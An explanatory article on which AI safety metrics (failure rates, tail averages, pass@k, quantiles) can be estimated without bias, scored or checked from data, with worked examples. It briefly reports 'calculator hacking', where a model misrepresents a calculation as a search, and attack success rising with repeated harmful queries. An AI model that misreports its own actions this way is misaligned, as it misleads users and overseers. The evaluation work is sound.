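# Which AI safety metrics can in principle be estimated and checked from data

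## What it means to estimate, score or check a safety metric

A safety metric summarises an AI system's behaviour as a single value. A developer may publish the share of conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the average damage in a coding agent's worst sessions, or the difference between two groups of users in how often the system wrongly refuses them. Developers, customers and regulators use such values to decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit it. How far they can rely on a value depends partly on whether it can be estimated from data, and partly on whether anyone can find out afterwards that it was wrong. Some metrics do well on both counts, but others fail in particular ways however much data anyone collects. The theory that distinguishes them began with work on unbiased estimation in the 1940s and developed further in forecasting and finance.

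Typically, a developer reports a metric's value before release, and an auditor later sees outcomes, such as whether each conversation contained a failure. The auditor never sees the true value, because a rate or an average describes the system's long-run behaviour and cannot be read from any single record.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a case at OpenAI. The team took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed the last reply and had a candidate model, GPT-5.4, write a new one. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the resulting rates served as forecasts. The team froze its final forecasts after the release, but before any member had looked at the outcomes, and then ran the same graders on real traffic. For help with violent wrongdoing, the forecast and the observed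 rate were both 15.9 per 100,000 replies. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. A sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 12 cases at the forecast rate, compared with about 246 at the observed rate. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the forecast was wrong.

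Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a naive guess that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For calculator hacking the naive guess was 11.0, which was also wrong but closer. They scored both methods by giving each a penalty for every reply, −log p if the reply contained the failure and −log(1−p) if it did not, where p is the forecast rate. On average this penalty is lowest when p is the true rate. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its mean penalty over all 20 was no lower than the naive guess's. An auditor can therefore show that a report is wrong and still rank it above another, but doing both requires different tools. Both tools were available here because the metric was a plain failure rate, which is about the easiest kind of metric to work with.

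### Outcomes, metrics and pooling

Let Y be the outcome of one use of the system, such as a harm score, a pass or fail, or a rater's vote. The *outcome distribution*, F, gives the probability of each possible Y when the system is put to a stated use. The stated use matters because one published figure can refer to two different distributions. *New Report* (2026), a summary of evaluation methods from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

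A *functional* is a rule that assigns a number or a choice to every outcome distribution, and every safety metric is a functional. Suppose a coding agent does no harm in 90% of its sessions and harm of size 10 in the rest. The mean, median and variance are three functionals of this same distribution. The mean harm is 1. The median, the value with half the sessions on either side, is 0. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 9.

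Most published safety metrics are failure rates, such as the share of chats in which an assistant explains how to make a poison. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and fails. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. A tail average accounts for severity, for example by taking the mean damage in the worst 10% of an agent's sessions. Finance calls this expected shortfall, and AI papers usually call it CVaR. Other metrics are ratios of two averages, such as the share of a moderation filter's blocked messages that were really harmful. A metric can also be a gap between groups. If the filter wrongly blocks 3% of harmless messages in English and 7% in Swahili, the gap is four percentage points. Some metrics are not numbers, such as the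 winning reply when raters rank three candidates and a voting rule picks one.

*Pooling* two outcome distributions (statisticians say "mixture") means drawing each outcome from one or the other at random, with fixed odds. Anyone who merges the logs of two deployments does this. If a hospital's assistant fails in 2% of chats and a school's in 6%, an even pool of the two fails in 4%. Ratios don't generally average this way. Suppose a filter blocks 10 messages at the hospital, 9 of them harmful, and 1,000 at the school, 100 of them harmful. The harmful share of blocked messages is 90% at the hospital and 10% at the school, but in the merged logs it is 109 out of 1,010, or 10.8%. Most of the impossibility proofs in this subject start from the fact that pooling affects different metrics in different ways.

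### Five questions about a metric

"Can we measure it?" runs together several questions that have separate answers.

1. Does the distribution that the data come from determine the metric?
2. Is there an estimate that converges to the true value as data accumulate?
3. Is there an estimate from a fixed number of outcomes that is right on average, whatever the outcome distribution?
4. Can outcomes rank two rival reports, so that a true report beats a false one?
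5. Can outcomes show that a single report is false, with no rival to compare it to?

A metric is *identified* if the distribution of the data determines its value. If a developer keeps only the conversations that users flagged, the failure rate across all conversations is not identified, because the logs would be the same whatever the failure rate among the unflagged ones. This is different from being "identifiable" in the theory of scoring, which means that a certain checking function exists for the metric. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) warns that the scoring term differs from the identifiability of parameters in a statistical model.

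An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the sample grows, and *unbiased* if it is right on average at a fixed sample size. The sample median can be consistent but biased, as it is for the coding agent, whose true median harm is 0. Suppose an auditor samples three sessions and takes the middle value. That value is 10 whenever at least two of the three went wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time, so the average over many such audits is 0.28. With five sessions the average falls to about 0.09, and it keeps shrinking towards 0 as the sample grows. Combining many small audits does not remove the bias, because the average of a thousand three-session audits will be near 0.28 and will stay there even if a million more are added.

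Ranking reports requires a *scoring function*, a penalty S(x, y) that depends on the report x and the outcome y. Suppose the metric is the agent's mean harm, which is 1, and one developer reports 1 while a rival reports 0. Under squared error, (x − y)², the true report has an average penalty of 9 and the false one 10. Under absolute error, |x − y|, the true report averages 1.8 and the false one 1.0, so the false report wins. More data would not change this, because average absolute error is lowest at the median rather than the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) argues that, for this reason, the common practice of asking for "some" forecast and grading it with "some" error measure is not meaningful. The evaluator has to name the metric, then use a penalty whose average is lowest when the report equals the metric's true value.

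For a single report, the corresponding tool is an *identification function*, V(x, y), whose average is zero exactly when the report is true. For the mean, this function is x − y. If a developer claims a mean harm of 1, the differences between 1 and the recorded harms should average zero. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) likewise uses scoring functions to compare forecasts and identification functions to validate one. According to *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016), a paper on checking banks' risk reports, a single-number metric with an identification function also has a suitable scoring function under some additional assumptions. Whether that held for reports of two or more numbers was still unclear when the paper appeared.

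An auditor with a million sessions from one unchanging agent can estimate almost any metric from the records and see which report is closer to the estimate, so a metric without a scoring function can still be checked in some cases. But auditors seldom have this much data from one stable situation. A developer issues a new forecast for each model version, each month's traffic or even each request, and the auditor may get only a handful of outcomes for each before the situation changes. A scoring function lets the auditor add up penalties across these situations and still expect a truthful reporter to have a lower total than an untruthful one. The auditor can also pool outcomes across situations to refute false reports if the metric has an identification function. When a metric lacks these functions, the auditor must find enough outcomes from one stable situation or ask the developer to report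 something more.

### Two meanings of "consistent"

The word "consistent" has two unrelated senses in this section. A consistent *estimator* computes a value from data, and that value approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. A consistent *scoring function* assigns a penalty to a reported value, and the expected penalty is lowest when the reported value is the true one. A metric can have a consistent estimator but no useful consistent scoring function. Gneiting traces the second sense to the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan, who asked in 1985 that forecasters be graded by a measure consistent with the instruction they had received.

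The word "useful" excludes scoring functions that are consistent but can't rank reports. For example, a penalty of 7 for every report and every outcome is consistent for any metric, because the expected penalty is never lower at a false value than at the true one. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this holds for all constant functions. A useful scoring function must be *strictly* consistent, meaning that the expected penalty is lower at the true value than at any other. A metric that has a strictly consistent scoring function is *elicitable*.

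### Three metrics, three sets of answers

The mean, the variance and the median show that whether a metric can be estimated, scored or checked are questions that can have different answers for the same metric. If harm scores have an upper limit and the median is unique, all three metrics are identified and have estimates that converge.

| Metric | Unbiased estimator | Scoring function of its own | Identification function of its own |
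|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | no |
| Median | in general, no | yes | yes, for continuous outcomes |

The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the mean at any sample size. Squared error ranks competing reports of the mean. A single report x can be checked against outcomes y, because x − y has an expected value of zero only when x is the true mean. The same is true of a failure rate, because it is the mean of outcomes coded 0 and 1.

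The sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator, is an unbiased estimator of the variance from as few as two outcomes. But no penalty computed from a reported variance and one outcome is lowest on average only when the reported variance is the true one. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* lists the variance, along with expected shortfall, among the important quantities that have neither a scoring function nor an identification function. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) uses the variance as its example of a metric that evaluators can score if the developer reports it together with other quantities, but not alone.

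Absolute error ranks reports of the median correctly, but in general no estimator of the median is unbiased, meaning right on average. Hedayat, Cheng and Pajda-De La O (2019), in *Existence of unbiased estimation for the minimum, maximum, and median*, proved this for samples from a finite population, such as a year's stored conversations. They showed that no sampling method short of a full census allows an unbiased estimate of the median.

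So a metric can have an unbiased estimator even if it can't be scored, and vice versa. An evaluator who checks only for an unbiased estimator will accept the variance and reject the median, and one who checks only whether a metric can be scored will do the opposite.

### Impossible and merely expensive

These answers hold "in principle", meaning that the evaluator can draw as many independent outcomes as she likes from the distribution the metric describes. For unbiasedness, she may choose any sample size but must fix it in advance. If the answer is "no" under these assumptions, more data won't change it. For example, no larger sample will produce a scoring function for the variance. Adding an assumption sometimes does change the answer. If the evaluator already knows the mean, the variance is the average of the squared deviations from it, which she can compute for each session, and squared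 error can score that average.

A metric that gets a "yes" may still take an impractical amount of data to estimate. The rate of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations passes all five tests, but a sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate its method can estimate in practice far higher, at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages.

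A "yes" can also depend on assumptions. Suppose a system has a mean harm of 1, and we add an outcome with a harm of one billion that occurs once in a billion sessions. The mean roughly doubles, but a sample of a million sessions has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including that outcome. Even though the mean has an identification function, if harm has no upper limit, a sample of any fixed size can miss a disaster that is rare but large enough to change the mean substantially. If harm scores are capped at 10, a large enough finite sample will, with high probability, reveal an error of any given size in the claimed mean.

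The last problem that "in principle" leaves out is data from the wrong distribution. Users may change their habits after a release, or a test environment may differ from the real product. Williams and colleagues attribute their miss on calculator hacking mainly to differences between the simulated and production environments. More simulated conversations would have given them a more precise estimate of the rate in the simulation, but they wanted the rate in production.

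## 1946 onward: which quantities have an unbiased estimator

Suppose every outcome comes from the right distribution, but the auditor has only a fixed number of outcomes, n. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, whatever that distribution is. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a metric to have such an estimate. He also proved that, over a wide enough class of distributions, a metric that meets the condition has exactly one unbiased estimate that ignores the order of the outcomes, and that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance. For a failure rate, the condition can be proved in a few lines.

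### Polynomials in the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. An estimate is a rule that assigns a number to every possible record of the trials. A record with j failures has probability p^j(1−p)^(n−j), and the mean of the estimate is the sum, over all records, of each record's number times its probability. No term in this sum contains a power of p above n, so for any rule the mean is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. For example, if the estimate from two trials is a for no failures, b for one and d for two, its mean is a(1−p)² + 2bp(1−p) + dp². No choice of a, b and d makes this equal to p³ or 1/p for every p.

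Every polynomial in p of degree n or less has an unbiased estimate. Such a polynomial is a weighted sum of powers p^k with k no larger than n, so it is enough to estimate each power. Let c be the number of failures in the record and C(n,k) the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The share of these choices in which all k trials failed is C(c,k)/C(n,k). Each choice has probability p^k of containing only failures, so this share is p^k on average. In *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022) credit Andrei Kolmogorov's 1950 work with the same result for any finite number of outcome types, such as five grades of severity. In that case, the metric must be a polynomial in the probabilities of the types.

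### U-statistics

Averaging over small subsets works for many other metrics. Hoeffding studied the general method in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). It uses a function of m outcomes, the *kernel*, whose mean equals the metric. Averaging the kernel over every subset of m outcomes in the record gives a *U-statistic*, which is unbiased because each subset is itself a sample of m independent outcomes.

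The kernel for the variance is half the squared difference between two outcomes, (x − y)²/2. If the outcomes are independent with mean μ, the mean of (x − y)² is 2E[x²] − 2μ², which is twice the variance. For the coding agent that does harm of size 10 in a tenth of its sessions, two sessions differ with probability 0.18, and half the squared difference is then 50, so the kernel averages 9, the true variance. Averaging the kernel over all pairs in a longer record gives the sample variance with n − 1 in the denominator, which is the sample's second central moment multiplied by n/(n − 1) to remove its bias. Halmos noted that no such multiplier removes the bias from the sample's central moments of order four or higher.

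Hoeffding proved that the error of a U-statistic, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as n grows if the square of the kernel has a finite mean. An auditor can therefore also attach a margin of error to the estimate. The kernel need not be smooth. *Total variation distance between stochastic polynomials and invariance principles* (Bally and Caramellino, 2018) mentions the largest absolute value among N outcomes as a possible kernel. Applied to harm scores, this kernel gives an unbiased estimate of the average worst harm in N sessions.

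### At least one failure in k tries

A user whose request is refused can ask again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers gave five models the same harmful queries 10,000 times each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% as the number of samples grew. The ranking of models also changed. A Llama model had answered fewer queries harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but it lost that advantage after 1,000 samples per query.

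For one query with failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1−p)^k. This is a polynomial of degree k, so an unbiased estimate exists only if n is at least k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the estimate popular under the name pass@k. They wanted the chance that at least one of k programs written by a model passes its tests, and c in their formula counts the passes. In a safety test c counts the failures, and the formula is

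1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of k-trial subsets that contain no failure, so the whole expression is a U-statistic whose kernel is 1 if a subset contains a failure and 0 otherwise.

An auditor runs a query 10 times, sees one failure and wants to estimate the chance of at least one failure in five tries. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten trials, 126 avoid the failure, so the subset formula gives 1 − 126/252, or 0.50. The plug-in method uses the observed failure rate of 0.1 and gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. One record can't show which method is biased, because the true failure rate is unknown. If the true rate were 0.1, the true chance would be 0.41, and over many records of 10 trials the subset formula would average 0.41 while the plug-in method would average 0.35. As Chen and colleagues explain, the plug-in method is equivalent to drawing the five trials from the record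 with replacement, so the same harmless trial can come up twice and the draws are not independent.

The plug-in average is 0.30 with five trials per record and 0.40 with 50. Chen and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k, and that a model can look better only because it has more samples. On a safety metric, the bias instead makes a system look safer when its developer tests it less.

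The formula needs n independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases applied to a single submission, which does not show what further attempts would produce. An auditor also cannot merge trials from different prompts before applying the formula. If one prompt never fails and another fails 20% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in five tries is 0 for the first and 0.67 for the second, an average of 0.34. Merging the trials gives a failure rate of 0.1, from which the formula would give a chance of 0.41.

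Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, for each of 159 harmful prompts, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. For most models, however, the average over prompts followed a much slower power law, because a small fraction of prompts had very low success rates per attempt. An unbiased estimate of the average therefore needs at least k trials on each prompt in the test. When k is too large for that, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extrapolates from a statistical model.

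### Pooling as a test for any metric

The polynomial argument extends to any kind of outcome. If each of n outcomes is drawn from distribution G with probability λ and from distribution F otherwise, a given pattern with j draws from G has probability λ^j(1−λ)^(n−j). Within each pattern, the mean of the estimate does not depend on λ, so the mean over all patterns is a polynomial in λ of degree at most n. For the estimate to be unbiased, this mean must equal the metric of the mixture of F and G, so the metric must also be a polynomial in λ of degree at most n for λ from 0 to 1.

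In 1969, Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann addressed Halmos's question of how few outcomes an unbiased estimate needs. They considered families of distributions that contain every mixture of their members. If a metric has an unbiased estimate, its value for a mixture of two members is a polynomial in the mixing proportion, and the highest degree among these polynomials is the smallest number of outcomes needed. When outcomes have only finitely many possible values, every metric that is polynomial in this way has an unbiased estimate. The mean has degree one and needs one outcome, while the variance has degree two and needs two.

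Many safety metrics fail the test because they jump or have a corner as λ changes, which a polynomial can't do. Let F be a deployment without harm and G one in which every session does harm of size 10, and pool them so that a share λ of sessions comes from G. The maximum possible harm in the pool is 0 at λ = 0 but 10 for every larger λ. The median jumps from 0 to 10 when λ passes one half, which is why the median harm had no unbiased estimate in general. Expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 10% of sessions, grows in proportion to λ until it reaches 10 at λ = 0.1, then stays there. Because of that corner, no estimate from a fixed number of sessions is unbiased for expected shortfall.

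The absolute difference between two rates also has a corner. If a filter wrongly blocks 7% of harmless messages in Swahili, the gap to English shrinks as the English rate rises to 7% and then widens again. Plugging in the observed rates tends to overstate such gaps. The squared gap is a polynomial of degree two in each rate, so two harmless messages from each language are enough for an unbiased estimate. The square root of that estimate is a biased estimate of the absolute gap.

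Ratios need a different argument because they can be smooth. Suppose one filter blocks 10% of messages, all of them harmful, and another blocks 20%, none of them harmful. If a share λ of the pooled messages comes from the first filter and the rest from the second, the harmful share of blocked messages is 0.1λ/(0.2 − 0.1λ), or λ/(2 − λ). If this were a polynomial P(λ), then P(λ)·(2 − λ) = λ would hold for all λ between 0 and 1. Two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the equation would also hold at λ = 2. But there it gives 0 = 2, so the harmful share is not a polynomial in λ.

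Neither 1/p nor log p has an unbiased estimator based on n trials. The estimate can take only finitely many values, so its mean is bounded, while 1/p and −log p grow without limit as p approaches 0. The odds of failure, p/(1−p), have no unbiased estimator for the same reason, since they grow without limit as p approaches 1. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (Somekh-Baruch, Leshem and Saligrama, 2016) gives the odds as a classical example.

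The lack of an unbiased estimator for log p affects scoring. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts could use a log penalty because each forecast was a stated rate. But if a developer supplies only a simulator, the auditor can draw samples from it but can't read off probabilities. Frongillo and colleagues proved that, in this case, no score computed from a fixed number of draws has a mean equal to the simulator's expected log penalty. Such a score does exist for the expected squared error, which is a polynomial.

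### Testing until something fails

All these impossibility results assume that the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose instead that she tests until the first failure and records the number of trials, N. Assume also that sessions are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. Let m be the mean of N. She always runs one trial, and with probability 1 − p it passes and she needs m more on average, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m and m = 1/p. N is therefore an unbiased estimate of the mean time to failure, measured in sessions. The polynomial argument does not apply because N has no upper limit.

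The same record yields an estimate of ln p. The chance of passing k trials in a row is (1−p)^k, and −ln p equals the infinite sum of (1−p)^k/k. The auditor therefore adds 1/k to a running total each time the system passes its k-th trial, stopping at the first failure. If the first failure comes on the fourth trial, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Over many repetitions, the totals average −ln p. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) uses this method. With a fixed number of trials, the obvious estimate, the logarithm of the observed rate, has infinite bias, because there is always some chance of seeing no failures and log 0 is minus infinity. Frongillo and colleagues make the log penalty usable in a related way, by drawing the sample size from a Poisson distribution, which also has no upper limit.

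A testing plan that works well for estimating 1/p can work poorly for estimating p, the failure rate. Someone who tests until the first failure, on trial N, might report 1/N as the failure rate. If p is 0.1, that estimate averages about 0.26. The only unbiased estimate of p under this plan is 1 if the first trial fails and 0 otherwise, which ignores all later trials.

Real tests can run only a limited number of trials, which again rules out an unbiased estimator of 1/p. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) proves that only polynomials in p have unbiased estimators when a sampling plan has finitely many stopping points. For example, if a system fails on average once in 1,000 sessions and the auditor stops at the first failure or after 1,000 sessions, the count she records averages 632 instead of 1,000. Without a cap, a failure with a rate of one in ten million takes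 ten million trials on average to appear, and testing a system that never fails would never end. Importance sampling, which draws from an altered model and reweights the results, can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate p itself.

For ratios, changing the sampling plan is much easier. If the auditor samples a fixed number of messages from those the filter blocked, rather than from all traffic, the harmful share of blocked messages is a simple proportion, and the share in the sample is an unbiased estimate of it.

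### When a small bias matters

Some statisticians never put much value on unbiasedness. Stein (1950), in *Unbiased Estimates with Minimum Variance*, judged the problem "not at present of much practical importance", though of some theoretical interest. The usual alternative is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which penalises both bias and random scatter. It doesn't single out one best estimator either, because no estimator has the smallest error for every true value (lecture notes, *STAT 801*, Simon Fraser University). For example, a rule that always answers 0.3 is useless in general but has zero error when the true value is 0.3.

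The plug-in method can have a smaller typical error (the root of the mean squared error) than the unbiased formula. With a failure rate of 0.1, 10 trials and k = 5, the typical error is 0.29 for the plug-in method and 0.33 for the unbiased formula. With 1,000 trials the choice hardly matters, because the plug-in bias is below 0.001 while the random error of either method is about 0.03. In general, the bias of a smooth plug-in estimate shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of trials, but the random error shrinks only like 1/√n.

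Unbiased estimates can also take impossible values. Suppose the filter is tested on two messages in each of two languages and wrongly blocks one in each. The unbiased estimate of the squared gap between the two error rates is −0.5, although a square can't be negative. Halmos drew attention to a similar paradox in estimating the square of a mean. Restricting the estimate to possible values introduces bias, as Somekh-Baruch and colleagues showed for a wide range of problems. Suppose an auditor knows that a failure rate lies between 1% and 5%. To be unbiased when the true rate is 1%, an estimate confined to that range must always equal 1%, but then it would also equal 1% when the true rate is 5%.

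The objection is right for one metric estimated from one large sample, where a bias that vanishes with n is harmless. Such a bias matters when an evaluation combines many small samples, because averaging doesn't remove it, as with the three-session audits of the median. If the auditor runs 1,000 prompts 10 times each, and every prompt has a failure rate of 0.1, the true chance of at least one failure in five tries is 0.41, but the plug-in estimates average 0.35, give or take 0.01.

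*Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018) gives a test that avoids the bias of plug-in estimates. An auditor could use it to check whether a filter's blocking depends on a message's language once the topic is fixed, even with thousands of topics and few messages on each. For each topic, the test estimates a squared measure of dependence. This measure is a polynomial of degree four in the underlying probabilities, so any topic with at least four messages can contribute an unbiased estimate. Suppose half the messages are in each language and the filter blocks half of them regardless of language. The plug-in estimate, which uses the observed frequencies in place of the probabilities, then averages 3/256 with four messages, almost a fifth of its largest possible value. Added up over thousands of topics, that would look like strong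 evidence of discrimination. The unbiased estimates average zero, and the test uses a weighted sum of them. The number of messages it needs to detect real dependence grows more slowly than the number of topics.

Bias in the estimates can also make the wrong system win a comparison. Frongillo and colleagues consider a score equal to the squared difference between the failure rate in n samples from a simulator and the true failure rate. The score's expected value contains an extra term, the variance of the sampled rate, which is smaller for simulators that seldom fail. If the true failure rate is 0.1 and n is 10, the simulator with the best expected score has a failure rate of about 0.056. If n is 5, the best simulator never fails. Subtracting an unbiased estimate of the variance from each score corrects this and requires only two draws per comparison.

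Choosing the candidate with the best estimate introduces bias, even when the estimate for each candidate is unbiased. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 50 prompts each, all 20 have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer publishes the lowest failure rate it measured. Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, but the published one averages 3%. To get an unbiased figure for the chosen version, the developer has to test it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

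## 1971–2011: which reported numbers a scoring function can rank correctly

Between 1971 and 2011, researchers in statistics, economics and computer science worked out which metrics have a strictly consistent scoring function and what form that function takes. Meanwhile, forecasters routinely scored one another's forecasts using whatever penalty was customary.

### Grading forecasts without naming the metric

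Gneiting surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals to see how researchers graded forecasts of a single number. In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 32 of 41 articles summarised performance as an average penalty. Of those 32, 21 used squared error, 10 used absolute error and 8 used absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, where x is the forecast and y is the outcome. Companies relied more on percentage error. In three of the four surveys he cites, about half of the respondents used it.

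He then simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and had three forecasters predict each day's value. The price was the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and a variance that changed daily. The "statistician" knew each day's variance and reported the price's true mean. The "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The table gives their average penalties, where relative error is |x − y|/x. The last row shows a fourth forecaster, who knew both each day's variance and which penalty would apply.

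| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the penalty | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean. Percentage error divides by the outcome, so any sizeable forecast gets an enormous penalty on a day when the price is close to zero, and the best report is as near to zero as possible. Relative error divides by the forecast, which favours high reports, and the best report is 2.366 times the mean.

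A grader who does not name the metric can still avoid this problem by announcing the penalty in advance so that forecasters can adapt. Using several penalties doesn't help if a different number minimises each one. For example, the US Census Bureau planned to grade its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting pointed out that the bureau's staff could not design estimates that minimise both.

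Weighting outcomes by severity can also change which report scores best. The coding agent from the first section does no harm in 90% of its sessions and harm of size 10 in the rest, so its mean harm is 1. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate that mean but thinks errors about serious incidents matter more, so she multiplies the squared error by the harm y. Harmless sessions now add nothing to the penalty, and the best report is 10. Gneiting proved a general version of this. If a penalty is consistent for some metric, multiplying it by a weight w(y) makes it consistent for the same metric of a different distribution, in which each outcome's probability is rescaled in proportion to its weight. With squared error, the report that minimises the expected weighted penalty is E[Y·w(Y)]/E[w(Y)]. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) uses this theorem to characterise a performance measure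 popular in hydrology.

### Penalties for the mean

Write μ for the true mean. The expected squared error of a report x is

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y).

The variance of the outcomes does not depend on the report x, so the expected penalty is lowest when x equals the true mean μ. Any other report raises the expected penalty by (x − μ)².

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage identified the whole family of penalties that work for the mean. Each comes from a convex function φ, a curve that never drops below its tangents:

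S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

This is the height of the curve above its tangent at x, measured at the outcome y. If we average over outcomes and subtract the expected penalty for reporting the true mean μ, the difference is φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x), which is the same height measured at μ. If φ is strictly convex, this difference is zero when x = μ and positive for every other report. Savage also proved that, under some smoothness conditions, no other penalties are consistent for the mean. These penalties are now called Bregman functions. John Maynard Keynes had derived the same formula in 1911, when he asked which error distributions make the arithmetic mean the most probable value.

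Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For a failure rate p, φ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives a penalty of −log p after a failure and −log(1 − p) after a pass, as in OpenAI's comparison of forecasts. Both penalties are lowest on average at the true rate, but they can rank two false rates differently. Suppose a system fails in 1% of chats, and two developers report 0.1% and 2.5%. Squared error ranks 0.1% as better because it is closer to 1%, while the log penalty ranks 2.5% as better because reporting 0.1% incurs a large penalty for each failure.

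Strict consistency guarantees only that the truth has a lower expected penalty than a false report. Fissler and Ziegel (2017) explain in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* that, for most single-number metrics, it also implies that when two false reports err in the same direction, the one nearer the truth has the lower expected penalty. A report of 0.5% therefore ranks higher than one of 0.1% under both penalties. When the reports lie on opposite sides of the truth, the ranking can depend on the penalty, so an evaluator who chooses the penalty after seeing the data can influence who wins. Fissler and Ziegel therefore recommend that the evaluator choose it beforehand and tell the forecasters.

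### Penalties for quantiles and expectiles

A developer might instead report a threshold that harm stays below in 90% of sessions. This is the 0.9-quantile of harm, which finance calls value at risk. For the τ-quantile, the standard penalty is τ(y − x) if the outcome y exceeds the report x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it does not.

Suppose τ = 0.9, harm is measured in hours of repair work, and the developer raises her report x by a small amount ε. The penalty rises by 0.1ε in sessions whose harm is below x and falls by 0.9ε in sessions whose harm is above it. If P is the probability that harm is at most x, the expected penalty changes by 0.1εP − 0.9ε(1 − P), or ε(P − 0.9). Raising the report therefore lowers the expected penalty when P is below 0.9 and increases it when P is above 0.9, so the best report is the 0.9 quantile. With τ = 0.5, the penalty is half the absolute error, and the best report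 is the median.

Other penalties for the same quantile replace the distances y − x and x − y with g(y) − g(x) and g(x) − g(y), where g is any increasing function. Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 showed that, under smoothness conditions, no other penalties work for that quantile. If repair times range from a minute to a year, an auditor can use the logarithm for g so that a few extreme sessions don't dominate the total.

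A quantile ignores how bad the worst cases are. The coding agent's 0.8-quantile is 0 whether its harmful sessions do harm of size 10 or 10,000. *Expectiles*, which Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987, take size into account. Their penalty is w(x − y)² if the harm exceeds the report and (1 − w)(x − y)² if it does not, for a chosen weight w between 0 and 1. The expected penalty is lowest where

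w · E[excess of Y over x] = (1 − w) · E[shortfall of Y below x],

counting the excess as zero in sessions that fall short, and vice versa. With w = 0.5 this gives the mean. For the coding agent and w = 0.9, the average excess is 0.1(10 − x) and the average shortfall is 0.9x. The equation becomes 0.09(10 − x) = 0.09x, so the expectile is 5. If the harmful sessions did harm of size 10,000, it would be 5,000. An expectile is harder to explain to a customer than a quantile, because w = 0.9 does not refer to 90% of sessions. It means that the sessions below the expectile account for 90% of the total distance between the outcomes and the expectile.

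### From ranking two reports to checking one

A smooth curve has zero slope at its lowest point, so if an expected penalty is lowest at the true value, the penalty's average slope there is zero. As *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) notes, if a penalty is convex and differentiable in the report, its slope is an identification function for the same metric. The slopes, omitting constant factors, are as follows.

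| Metric | Identification function V(x, y) |
|---|---|
| Mean | x − y |
| τ-quantile | −τ if y > x, otherwise 1 − τ |
| Expectile with weight w | w(x − y) if y > x, otherwise (1 − w)(x − y) |

Suppose a developer claims that 90% of sessions need at most 50 hours of repair, and an auditor finds that 160 out of 1,000 sessions needed more. The average of V is 0.84 × 0.1 − 0.16 × 0.9, or −0.06. If the claim were true, the average would be within about 0.02 of zero in 95% of such samples, so the auditor can reject the claim. A negative average means the reported threshold is too low.

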